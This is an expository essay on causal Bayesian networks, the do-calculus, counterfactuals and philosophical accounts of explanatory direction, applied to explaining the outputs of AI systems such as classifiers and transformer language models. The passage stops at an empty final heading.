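# Causal Bayesian networks and the do-calculus as a basis for explaining AI reasoning

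## What a causal graph says, and what the do-calculus does with it

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects together with a set of probabilities. Each node is a variable, each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no route along the arrows returns to its starting point (a structure called a directed acyclic graph). The probabilities give the chance of each value of a variable, given the values of its direct causes. With the diagram and the probabilities, one can work out what to expect after seeing something happen and what to expect after making it happen. The do-calculus is a set of three rules for predicting the results of an action from data collected without performing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the wider field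 to the American biologist Sewall Wright in 1921, with later contributions from econometrics, epidemiology, philosophy and computer science.

Why an AI system reached a conclusion is also a causal question, and researchers have applied these tools to it. The system may be an expert system built on a Bayesian network, a neural network that classifies images, or a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. How much the tools can explain in each case depends on the assumptions a user accepts by adopting a causal graph, which are easiest to see in an example much smaller than an AI system.

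### Arrows and independences

Suppose air pressure (A) is low or normal, a barometer's reading (B) is low or normal, and a storm (S) comes or does not. Pressure causes both the reading and the storm, which have no effect on each other or on the pressure, so the graph is B ← A → S. Pressure is low half the time. The barometer reads low with probability 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.2 when it is normal, and a storm comes with probability 0.9 when pressure is low and 0.1 when it is normal.

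A variable's direct causes are its parents in the graph, and its descendants are all the variables that one can reach from it by following arrows. A Bayesian network is a graph plus a probability distribution that factorises along it, meaning that the probability of any full assignment of values is a product with one term per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

For the weather example, the joint distribution is P(a, b, s) = P(a) P(b | a) P(s | a). Five numbers specify it, whereas an arbitrary distribution over three two-valued variables needs seven. This factorization does not require the arrows to represent causes. Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, distinguish a probabilistic interpretation of the graph, in which each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, from a causal one, in which the arrows also represent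 causal influences. Both interpretations apply to a causal Bayesian network.

The independence half has an older name in philosophy. Z screens X off from Y when, once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y. Pressure screens the reading off from the storm: on a low-pressure day the chance of a storm is 0.9 whether the barometer reads low or normal. The causal Markov condition generalises the point. Each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything that is not its effect. The condition is a substantive assumption, and it fails at once if someone leaves a common cause off the graph. Delete pressure from the example and what remains is two unconnected nodes, B and S, whose values nevertheless go together. Pearl accordingly requires that any factor which influences two or more variables enter the graph as a variable, even if nobody can measure it. (Whether the condition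 holds among the parts of a neural network is a separate matter.)

Larger graphs need a mechanical test for which independences follow, and the test is d-separation. A path between two variables is any succession of arrows linking them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the path contains a chain I → M → J or a fork I ← M → J whose middle variable M is in Z;
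- the path contains a collider I → M ← J, and neither M nor any descendant of M is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the graph.

The collider clause surprises people because knowing a common effect creates a connection between its causes, whereas knowing the middle variable of a chain or a fork cuts one. Suppose that a storm and a strike are independent, and that the ferry stops only if at least one of them occurs, and always does then. News of a strike is no evidence about the weather. But a passenger who knows that the ferry is not running, and then learns that there is no strike, can be certain of a storm.

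Observed independences reveal little about the direction of arrows beyond this asymmetry. The fork B ← A → S, the chain B → A → S and the chain S → A → B all imply only that B and S are independent given A. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and passive observation cannot distinguish them, however much data is collected. The collider B → A ← S belongs to a different class because it implies that the reading and the storm are independent when pressure is unknown. In the example they are dependent, so the data rule out the collider but not the other three graphs.

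Inferring a causal graph from data requires faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition. Faithfulness assumes that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies, so no causal paths cancel by coincidence. Pearl opens his paper with farmers who fumigate soil to kill eelworms and so raise their oat yields, where the fumigant may also help or harm the oats directly. If direct harm exactly offset the benefit from fewer eelworms, fumigation would show no association with yield even though it affects yield through both paths.

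*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a well-known result that, for any fixed graph, the unfaithful settings of the probabilities have measure zero. Roughly, this means that probabilities set at random have no chance of being unfaithful. The result is reassuring about systems whose parameters arose by accident, but less so about systems that somebody tuned. A good thermostat, for example, makes indoor temperature nearly independent of outdoor temperature by cancelling one causal path with another.

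### Seeing a low reading and forcing one

Suppose somebody sees that the barometer reads low. By Bayes' rule, the probability that pressure is low rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of a storm becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Suppose instead that somebody opens the case and pushes the needle to "low". Intuitively, this does not affect the weather.

The notation for the second case is do(B = low). An intervention do(X = x) sets X to x from outside, which cuts X off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism as it was. In the factorisation this means deleting one term. If T is the set of variables that someone sets, and t their new values, then

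P(v | do(t)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), taken over the variables not in T,

for every assignment v that agrees with t, and zero for every assignment that does not. This is the truncated factorisation. For the barometer, the term P(b | a) drops out and leaves P(a) P(s | a). The table compares the two distributions.

| Pressure | Reading | Storm | Probability with no intervention | Probability after do(B = low) |
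|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | yes | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| low | low | no | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| low | normal | yes | 0.09 | 0 |
| low | normal | no | 0.01 | 0 |
| normal | low | yes | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| normal | low | no | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| normal | normal | yes | 0.04 | 0 |
| normal | normal | no | 0.36 | 0 |

On days when the barometer is observed to read low, the probability of a storm is 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.74. After the intervention on the barometer, the probability of a storm is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same as before the intervention.

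The probabilities with no intervention are not enough to determine that second answer. The chain B → A → S gives the same eight numbers if B reads low with probability 0.5 and pressure is low with probability 0.8 after a low reading and 0.2 after a normal one. On that graph, however, pushing the needle would change the pressure, and P(S | do(B = low)) would be 0.74. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so they fit the same observations, but they predict different effects from pushing the needle. We need to know how barometers work to choose between them. The same one-way dependence is at issue in the philosophers' old puzzle of why a flagpole explains its shadow and not the reverse.

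### The three rules

The truncated factorisation is enough to answer any question about interventions if all the variables in it have been measured, but often some have not. In Pearl's example, farmers choose which plots to fumigate partly based on last year's eelworm population, which the analyst does not know. The do-calculus handles such cases by rewriting an expression that contains do as one that does not, using steps that the graph justifies.

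Let X, Y, Z and W be sets of variables with no members in common, where X or W may be empty. G(X̄) is the graph G with every arrow into X deleted, and G(Z̲) is G with every arrow out of Z deleted. The sign ⟂ means d-separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* gives the rules as follows:

Rule 1 permits inserting or deleting an observation Z if, once X has been set and W is known, Z carries no further information about Y.

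P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⟂ Z | X, W in G(X̄)

Rule 2 lets us exchange an action for an observation. Setting Z and observing Z give the same probabilities for Y if every path between Z and Y is blocked, except those that start with an arrow out of Z.

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⟂ Z | X, W in G(X̄, Z̲)

Rule 3 covers inserting or deleting an action. We can ignore an action that sets Z if it cannot affect Y.

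P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⟂ Z | X, W in G(X̄, Z̄*)

In rule 3, Z* is the set of nodes in Z that have no descendants in W once the arrows into X are removed. The restriction matters when W includes a consequence of Z. Observing that consequence is normally evidence about Z, and therefore about Z's causes. When Z is set by intervention, the consequence is no longer evidence about those causes, and dropping the intervention from the formula would wrongly treat it as evidence again.

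Rule 3 shows that forcing the barometer to read low does not change the probability of a storm. Let Z be the reading B and Y the storm S, with X and W empty. Deleting the arrow into B leaves A → S and an isolated B. No path joins B to S, so P(S | do(B = low)) = P(S) = 0.5.

A longer route to the same number yields a formula of much wider use. Begin by splitting the storm's probability over the two states of the pressure, which is ordinary probability theory:

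P(s | do(b)) = Σₐ P(s | do(b), a) P(a | do(b))

The last factor simplifies by rule 3. With the arrow into B deleted, no path connects B to A, so P(a | do(b)) = P(a): pushing the needle leaves the pressure alone. Rule 2 deals with the other factor. No arrows leave B in this graph, so there is nothing to delete, and the only path between B and S is the fork through A, which knowing A blocks. Hence P(s | do(b), a) = P(s | b, a), and

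P(s | do(b)) = Σₐ P(s | b, a) P(a) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

This is the back-door formula. The probability of a storm after merely seeing the reading is Σₐ P(s | b, a) P(a | b), which differs only in the weights on the states of the pressure. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2 after observing a low reading, because it is evidence of low pressure, but they stay at 0.5 and 0.5 after an intervention.

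Beyond the weather example, the formula gives the effect of X on Y whenever someone has measured a set of variables that contains no descendant of X and blocks every path from X to Y that begins with an arrow into X. Epidemiologists call this adjusting for confounders. Pearl added a way to determine from the graph which variables suffice.

The do-calculus is useful where no such adjustment is available. Pearl's example is smoking (X), tar in the lungs (Z) and lung cancer (Y), with an unmeasured genotype (U) that might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. The graph is X → Z → Y with a hidden fork X ← U → Y. Nobody can adjust for U, but the effect of smoking on cancer can be split over levels of tar, into P(z | do(x)) and P(y | do(x), z).

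Rule 2 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z | x), since the only other path from smoking to tar runs into a collider at cancer. The factor P(y | do(x), z) still contains an action, and no rule removes it directly. The way round is to add one. Rule 2 permits replacing the observation of tar by an intervention on it, and rule 3 then deletes the intervention on smoking, which can affect cancer only through tar. What is left is P(y | do(z)), the effect of tar on cancer, and the back-door formula gives that with smoking as the variable to adjust for. Assembled:

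P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

Every term on the right is a frequency that one could count in a survey. The formula is only as credible as two assumptions, which the graph expresses by omitting arrows: smoking has no effect on cancer except through tar, and the genotype has no effect on tar except through smoking.

### When the rules run out

An effect is identifiable if the graph and the observed distribution together determine its value, so that any two models that share both also share the effect. Every effect is identifiable when there are no hidden common causes, but only some are when there are.

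The barometer gives a simple example of an effect that can't be calculated from observational data. Suppose that pressure is unmeasured and that we don't know how a barometer works, so we allow for an arrow from reading to storm. In one model, the arrow has no effect and hidden pressure explains the whole association, so forcing a low reading leaves the probability of a storm at 0.5. In another, the hidden cause has no effect and the reading itself produces storms, with probability 0.74 when it is low and 0.26 when it is normal. Both models match all records of readings and storms but give different answers for the same intervention, so those records can't determine which answer is right.

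The do-calculus is sound, meaning that any equation its rules produce holds in every model with the given graph. Pearl proved this in 1995 but left open whether the rules were also complete, meaning that they can derive every identifiable effect. Two groups proved in 2006 that they are. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl did so with an algorithm that returns either a formula for the effect or the obstacle to identifying it. They describe this obstacle, which they call a hedge, in a companion paper of the same year, *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*. A hedge consists of two clusters of variables, one inside the other. Hidden common causes connect the variables within each cluster, both clusters feed into the outcome, and the intervention acts on variables in the larger cluster but none in the smaller. Reading and storm, with a hidden common cause and an arrow between them,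 form about the simplest hedge. The paper also extends the completeness result to effects within a subgroup, P(y | do(x), w).

Huang and Valtorta took an identification algorithm they had already proved complete and showed that each step follows from the rules of the do-calculus and ordinary probability. They also found that rule 1 is redundant, because wherever it applies, one can use rule 2 to turn the observation into an action and then rule 3 to delete the action.

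Because the do-calculus is complete, if no sequence of steps removes the do, then the assumptions and data are insufficient to identify the causal effect, and no other derivation would succeed. In his 2012 lecture *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl said that this "closes the chapter of nonparametric identification of causal effects".

That verdict depends on which distributions the analyst knows. The classical proofs assume the full joint distribution of all the measured variables. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) notes that completeness had no general definition, supplies one, and confirms the classical results under it. It then shows that completeness fails when the analyst may start from an arbitrary collection of partial distributions. The counterexample has four measured variables, X, W, Z and T, and one hidden one.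 The joint distributions of three pairs (X with Z, X with T, and Z with W) determine the joint distribution of W and T, but no sequence of the rules derives it from them. The paper's definition is fairly strict, since a derivation may only rewrite terms already in the expression, not introduce new quantities. Still, people who combine several partial studies to draw causal conclusions are in roughly this position, and for them a failed derivation no longer proves that the answer can't be determined from what they know.

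The rules of the do-calculus are nonparametric, meaning they use the arrows in the graph but assume nothing about the shape of the functions behind them. If the relations are known to be linear, some effects become identifiable that are not identifiable from the graph alone. The do-calculus also takes the graph as given. Pearl names this as the basic limitation of his method, because the results depend on the causal assumptions in the graph, which observational studies usually cannot test.

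### Structural models and what would have happened

Some explanatory questions concern a single case. For example, last Tuesday had low pressure, a low reading and a storm. Would the storm have come if the pressure had been normal? A causal Bayesian network gives the frequency of storms, 0.1, across all days on which someone sets the pressure to normal. It cannot hold fixed what else was true of that Tuesday.

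A structural causal model replaces each probability table in a causal Bayesian network with a function that computes the variable from its direct causes and possibly from noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Formally, it consists of noise variables U with a probability distribution over them, modelled variables V, and one function for each variable in V. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. The noise is the only source of randomness, so fixing its values determines the values of all the modelled variables.

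A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes the standard way to compute one in three steps: inferring the noise from what actually happened (abduction), changing the equation for the variable in question (action), and recomputing everything downstream with the same noise (prediction).

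Suppose that on nine days in ten the weather is "regular", and a storm comes exactly when pressure is low. On the remaining days it is "contrary", and a storm comes exactly when pressure is normal. This equation reproduces the storm probabilities of 0.9 under low pressure and 0.1 under normal pressure. Last Tuesday had low pressure and a storm, so the day was regular. If the pressure had been set to normal on that same regular day, the storm would certainly not have come.

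A different equation reproduces the same probabilities. Let each day have a "resistance" drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and let a storm come when the resistance is below 0.9 under low pressure, or below 0.1 under normal pressure. Tuesday's storm now shows only that the resistance was below 0.9. Under normal pressure the storm would still have come if it was below 0.1, which has probability 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The two models agree on every observation and on every possible experiment, and they disagree about Tuesday. (About the barometer they do agree. Neither storm equation mentions the reading, so the storm would have come whatever the needle showed.)

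Counterfactuals also come up when we ask by which route a cause produced its effect. If we add a ship's captain who decides whether to stay in port after looking at the barometer and the sky, pressure affects the decision both through the barometer reading and by a route that bypasses it. In this example, the captain stays in port with probability 0.9 when pressure and reading are both low, 0.5 when only the pressure is low, 0.6 when only the reading is low, and 0.1 when neither is low. Going from normal to low pressure raises the probability of staying from 0.20 to 0.82, a total effect of 0.62.

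Pearl distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. The controlled direct effect holds the intermediate variable at a chosen value and varies the cause:

CDE(m) = E(Y with X set to 1 and M to m) − E(Y with X set to 0 and M to m)

With the needle stuck at "low" the effect of pressure on the captain is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and with the needle stuck at "normal" it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The natural direct effect instead leaves the intermediate variable at whatever value it would have had without the change in the cause:

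NDE = E(Y with X = 1 and M as it would be under X = 0) − E(Y with X = 0)

If the noises are independent, the natural direct effect is the average of the two controlled effects, weighted by how often the barometer reads low on normal days, which gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.38. The natural indirect effect, here 0.30, holds the cause at its old value and changes only the intermediate variable, to the value it would have had if the cause had changed. The two natural effects sum to 0.68, more than the total of 0.62, because the captain's response to the reading depends on the pressure. So "how much of the effect went through the barometer?" need not have a single answer, even when every number in the model is known. The controlled effect is defined by interventions, so an experimenter can measure it by jamming the needle. The natural effects combine the value of one variable under the changed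 pressure with the value of another under the original pressure, and no single experiment can produce both conditions.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Observational questions are about which things tend to occur together, interventional questions are about what happens if someone acts, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a given case if something had been different. The answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below it. Someone who knows how each case would have gone under every setting of a variable can work out the average result of each setting. Observing amounts to intervening on no variables, so interventional answers include the observational ones.

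A lower level does not always determine a higher one, as the weather examples showed. The fork and the chain agree at the observational level but disagree about the effect of intervening on the needle, and the two storm equations agree at the interventional level but disagree about the counterfactual for Tuesday. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues have proved that this is the usual case. A lower level determines a higher one, for a given structural causal model, if every model that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. Their causal hierarchy theorem, which *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates formally, shows that the models for which this happens form a set of measure zero among all structural causal models. So for almost any system, some other model fits all the observations but gets the interventions wrong, and some other model fits all the experiments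 but gets the counterfactuals wrong.

Ibeling and Icard give an example in which X and U are fair coins, and Y is 1 exactly when X and U match. Changing X would always change Y. Yet Y is 1 half the time whatever anyone does to X, so a randomised experiment would find no effect, just as it would if Y were a coin with no connection to X. They also prove a topological version of the theorem, in which the exceptional models are negligible in a different mathematical sense. It implies that statistical data can never verify any assumption that would generally allow counterfactuals to be inferred from experiments. This remains true even when the time order of the variables is known.

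The theorem only rules out drawing the causal conclusion from the observational data alone. It covers all structural models, with no assumptions to narrow them down, but causal inference always makes some assumptions. A graph is one such assumption, and given the fork, the observational data do yield 0.5 for the needle. How much this limit matters for explaining an AI system depends on which causal system one is trying to explain.

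### The domain graph and the computation graph

Suppose a short program takes a barometer reading and prints the probability of a storm. It first computes the probability that pressure is low, which is 0.8 after a low reading and 0.2 after a normal one. It then uses that probability to compute the forecast, which is 0.74 after a low reading and 0.26 after a normal one. Someone asks why it printed 0.74.

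The reply could use the domain graph, which is the causal graph of the things in the world that a system reasons about. Here that is again B ← A → S. It could also use the computation graph, which is the causal graph of the steps by which the system computes its output. For this program, that is the chain input reading → estimate of the pressure → forecast.

In the world, pressure causes the barometer reading, but in the program, the reading causes the estimate of the pressure. Pushing the needle on a real barometer does not affect the storm, while changing the program's input from "normal" to "low" raises its forecast from 0.26 to 0.74. A user who is told only that the low reading was the decisive factor could easily conclude that low readings cause storms, when the reading caused only the forecast.

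The domain graph of a disease or a storm is a hypothesis, and the hierarchy theorem applies to it fully. Anyone who has a program's code can inspect its computation graph, set any intermediate value and rerun the rest. If the program uses no randomness, rerunning it with one value changed answers the counterfactual directly, because there is no hidden noise to infer. The exact graph of a large neural network is also available, but it is hard to interpret because it has billions of nodes, none of which has a label such as "estimate of the pressure".

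## The view that arrows give explanation its direction

Anyone who knows the weather program can deduce its forecast from the barometer reading, and the reading from the forecast. Yet the low reading explains why the program printed 0.74, and not the other way around. This one-way relation is called an explanatory asymmetry. On one view, the asymmetry comes from causation, so an explanation has to follow the arrows of a causal graph. Philosophers came to this view after two accounts of explanation that left out causes had difficulty with such cases.

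### Explaining without arrows

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the philosophy of science in the mid-twentieth century, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and particular facts. The standard counterexample, which goes back to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, concerns a flagpole. One can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this seems a good explanation of the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the angle and the same law, but hardly anyone thinks that the shadow explains why the pole is that tall.

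Hempel knew of such cases but did not change his view. Woodward (2022) reports in *Flagpoles anyone?* that Hempel attributed the direction of explanation to "pragmatic" matters. People may find it more natural to reason from causes to effects, but on Hempel's view this is a fact about their psychology, and a deduction from effects to causes is no worse as an explanation.

Deduction also lets in irrelevant facts. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) gives the example of explaining that a rock is not alive by saying that nobody watered it. Around 1970 the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed replacing deduction with statistical relevance. Under his proposal, a factor helps explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability and no other factor screens it off. Watering a rock does not change the probability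 that it is alive, so the lack of water explains nothing. The barometer reading does not explain the storm either, because pressure screens it off.

However, statistical relevance has no direction. Low pressure raises the probability of a storm from 0.5 to 0.9, and a storm raises the probability of low pressure from 0.5 to 0.9. Screening-off does not give a direction either, because pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm in both the fork B ← A → S and its Markov equivalent, the chain B → A → S. With only two variables, such as pole height and shadow length, any joint distribution factorises both as P(h) P(s | h) and as P(s) P(h | s), so the graphs H → S and S → H fit the same records equally well. Salmon himself later turned to causal processes.

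### The pole, the sun and the lamp

The causal answer adds to the law a claim about which variables respond to which. Let H be the height of the pole, A the sun's angle above the horizon, and S the length of the shadow on level ground. The graph is H → S ← A, and the structural causal model has one equation for the shadow:

S = H / tan A

Whoever put up the pole chose its height H, and the time of day determines the sun's angle A. With a 10 m pole and the sun at 45 degrees, tan A is 1 and the shadow is 10 m long.

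This equation is algebraically equivalent to H = S × tan A, but the two differ as structural equations, because a structural equation describes how the variable on the left gets its value.

If somebody replaces the 10 m pole with a 15 m one, the equation for the shadow still holds, so the shadow grows to 15 m. If somebody instead keeps the 10 m pole and lights the far half of its shadow with a lamp, the intervention is do(S = 5). This overrides the equation for the shadow, but the shadow does not cause the pole's height or the sun's angle, so they stay at 10 m and 45 degrees. A visitor who deduced the pole's height from the shortened shadow would wrongly get 5 m. The table compares this model with one in which the arrow is reversed.

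| Situation, with the sun at 45 degrees | Pole causes shadow | Shadow causes pole |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | pole 10 m, shadow 10 m | pole 10 m, shadow 10 m |
| Somebody puts up a 15 m pole | shadow grows to 15 m | shadow stays at 10 m |
| A lamp shortens the shadow to 5 m | pole stays at 10 m | pole shrinks to 5 m |

Woodward's theory of causation generalises this test. X causes Y if and only if it is possible to intervene to change X, and Y would change under some such intervention. In his theory of explanation, which builds on this, to explain something is to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The height of the pole helps to explain the shadow because we can say how long the shadow would have been if somebody had put up a taller pole. The reverse deduction gives a false answer when we use it to say how tall the pole would have been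 if somebody had shortened the shadow. This gives us a non-psychological reason to prefer one direction, which Hempel thought we didn't have.

The same idea applies to the rock, since no intervention on its water supply would bring it to life. *Causal Theories of Explanation* (2014) lists several counterexamples to Hempel's account in which explanation seems to depend on causation in this way. They involve asymmetry, irrelevance and preemption (one cause acting before another that would have had the same effect).

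A law alone does not always show which quantities explain which. Woodward considers a gas that obeys PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, T temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. In a rigid tank, heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by a tenth, and volume and temperature cause the pressure. If the same gas is instead under a movable piston with a weight on top, the same heating raises its volume by a tenth. The weight fixes the pressure, and pressure and temperature cause the volume. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and two co-authors concluded from an example like this that a single directed graph cannot represent the system. Woodward responds by drawing one graph for the tank and another for the piston.

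Woodward has two objections to using the order of events in time, instead of arrows, to give explanation its direction. A shadow does appear slightly after the light that produces it, because light takes time to travel. But we often judge causal direction without any information about timing, and some variables, such as a country's output over a quarter, have no precise time at all. Hempel could also accept the time order and ask why it should matter to an explanation, a question the lamp example answers but time order alone does not.

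### Where the arrows come from

An obvious complaint is that the causal answer assumes what it is meant to explain. The modeler draws the arrow from pole to shadow before calculating anything. Woodward concedes that intervention is itself a causal notion, directed from the act of intervening to the variable it sets. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" expresses the general point that nobody can derive causal conclusions from premises that contain no causal claims.

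Interventionists reply that the circularity is harmless in a particular case. To test whether the shadow affects the pole, we need to know that the lamp affects the shadow and has no separate influence on the pole, but we don't need to know already how the shadow and pole are related. This reply still explains one arrow by means of another, so it will not satisfy someone puzzled by causal direction in general.

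Woodward therefore looks for features of the world that go with causal direction and that an observer can detect without intervening. Suppose that either a pole's height and the sun's angle cause the length of its shadow, or the shadow's length and the sun's angle cause the pole's height, and that no common cause is missing. In records of many poles at many times of day, the sun's angle is correlated with shadow length but not with pole height. If, as Woodward assumes, variables with no causal connection are statistically independent, these records favour the first possibility.

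For example, as the sun climbs from 30 to 45 to 60 degrees, the shadow of a 10 m pole shrinks from 17.3 to 10 to 5.8 m. If the sun's elevation and the shadow's length were separate causes of the pole's height, they would have to change together all day, for no reason, to keep the height at exactly 10 m.

Daniel Hausman went further in 1998, arguing that causal priority consists in a pattern of this kind, in which the effects of a common cause are connected and the causes of a common effect are not. On this view, if an effect had only one cause, the relation between them would have no causal direction. Woodward does not accept this, because intervening on that cause could still change the effect.

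Elliott and Lange (2022), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, doubt that statistical independence gives causation its direction. They imagine someone blowing up flagpoles over the course of a day, which happens to make the heights of the poles an observer sees correlate with the angle of the sun. Height and angle are then no longer independent, but the poles still cause the shadows and not the other way round. They also point out that a follower of Hempel can accept all of Woodward's statistics, and agree that the patterns match our judgments of direction, but still maintain that the direction comes from us.

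Woodward says he is not defining causal direction, and the exploding flagpoles do not undermine his point as a claim about evidence. But his point does not refute Cartwright, because the inference relied on causal inputs: an assumption about independence, a short list of causal hypotheses and a guarantee that no common cause was missing.

How much this matters depends on how well somebody can justify the arrows. Sani and colleagues want to explain the output of image classifiers by learning a causal graph from data. The variables are the classifier's prediction and features that people can recognise, such as the colour of a bird's wing. They assume from the start that a feature of the image may cause the prediction but the prediction may not cause a feature. This assumption is very safe, since running a classifier on a photograph does not change what is in it. An arrow between two symptoms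 of a poorly understood disease would need much more justification.

### A tower built for its shadow

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who shares Hempel's view that the direction of explanation depends on context, tells a story about a tower in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Its owner chose the height so that the shadow would fall on a particular terrace at a particular hour. If someone asks why the tower is so tall, the answer is that its shadow had to reach the terrace. The shadow seems to explain the height, a direction that the causal account rules out.

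Woodward's reply is that the owner's intention explains the height. The graph is

intended shadow → height of tower → actual shadow

and the arrows point the usual way throughout. If the owner wanted a 10 m shadow at an hour when the sun stands at 45 degrees, he built 10 m of tower, and if he had wanted 15 m of shadow he would have built 15 m. Shortening the actual shadow with a lamp would leave the tower as it is. The explanation would hold even if a neighbour's wall went up first and the shadow never reached the terrace.

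The reply seems right about the tower, but it does not address van Fraassen's wider conclusion that what counts as an explanation depends on the interests of the person who asks.

Trained neural networks resemble the tower in this respect. Training adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) until its outputs are close to the desired ones, so an explanation of a weight's value will mention outputs the network produced during training. But the output it produces today has no effect on the weights that produced it.

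### Direction without causes

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler explained why nobody could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its bridges exactly once. Such a walk is possible only if the number of land areas with an odd number of bridges is zero or two, and in Königsberg it was four. The layout explains why the walk is impossible, but not the other way round. Yet the layout does not cause the impossibility in any ordinary sense, because the impossibility follows from it mathematically. If an explanation can have a direction without causation, then causation may not be the general source of explanatory direction.

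Woodward answers by extending his reasoning about coincidence. The builders' plans caused the layout. If the impossibility of the walk also explained the layout, it would have two separate explanations that always go together for no stated reason. It is simpler to suppose that the plans explain the layout and the layout explains the impossibility.

Elliott and Lange find no unexplained coincidence, whichever direction the mathematical explanation takes. The builders determined whether the walk was possible when they chose the layout, so their plans account for the correlation. If having a causal explanation made a mathematical one redundant, it would also make Euler's explanation redundant. They add that whether something counts as an explanation does not usually depend on what other explanations exist.

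Elliott and Lange seem to have the stronger argument here. Woodward's other, more tentative example is that the stability of the planets' orbits may depend on space having three dimensions. This would be true only if Newton's laws would have been the same in four-dimensional space, and he doubts that anyone could test that.

An interventionist can defend the narrower claim that arrows give causal explanations their direction. Woodward says he mostly means causal explanation, and he does not insist that every explanation must have a direction. The narrower claim covers most questions about why a program printed a given output, because those questions concern a process that ran on a machine.

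### Running a language model backwards

Language models raise the flagpole problem again. Most current ones are transformers, neural networks that split a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network computes a list of numbers called an activation. Several of its operations lose information when applied to arbitrary numbers. Normalisation, for instance, rescales lists to a standard size, so lists that differ only in scale become nearly identical. One might therefore expect different prompts to end in the same activation occasionally.

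In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, the function from prompts to the final activation at the last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different activations.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means roughly that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by showing how to construct weights that give the two prompts different final activations. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final activations. Training does not change this, because a step of gradient descent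 (the usual training method, which adjusts the weights to reduce error) cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero.

The conditions are fairly broad:

- the transformer is decoder-only, so each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, and the vocabulary and prompt length are finite;
- its components are real-analytic;
- its starting weights come from a continuous distribution;
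- training takes a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Collisions occur if two tokens have exactly the same numerical code. The proof also doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds the weights to a coarse grid. Since every computer rounds numbers to some degree, the evidence that models in actual use avoid collisions comes partly from experiments. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no collisions. They also found none in models with weights quantised to 4 or 8 bits.

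Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their procedure needs the activations of one layer at every token position. For each token in order, it runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces the recorded activation. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. The theorem implies that the activation at the last position would be enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work.

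*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because they consist of operations that are not invertible. They are invertible only when the inputs are restricted. Without that restriction, an input constructed to reproduce a model's output may not resemble the original input at all.

Within those limits, deduction works in both directions. For example, a model with forty layers might receive a prompt that reports a low barometer reading and asks for a forecast. Given the weights, the prompt determines the activations at layer 20 and those activations determine the prompt, so each explains the other by Hempel's criterion.

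Interventions distinguish them. If we change "low" to "normal" in the prompt and run the model again, the activations at layer 20 change. Suppose we instead keep the original prompt and, partway through the run, overwrite the activations at layer 20 with those from the "normal" prompt. The later layers and the forecast may change, but the word in the prompt is still "low" and the first nineteen layers are unchanged. Applying the recovery procedure to layer 20 would then reconstruct the wrong prompt, just as the visitor who measured the lamplit shadow got the wrong height.

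Injectivity also complicates the common practice of studying networks with probes, which are small models trained to read some property of the input off the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues observe that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. A successful probe is also weak evidence that the network used the property. If the final activation identifies the entire prompt, it carries the spelling mistakes and the greeting along with the barometer reading. A simple probe's success does show that the property is easy to extract, but finding out whether the property affected the forecast requires changing it and seeing what happens to the forecast.

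### Functions that cannot be inverted

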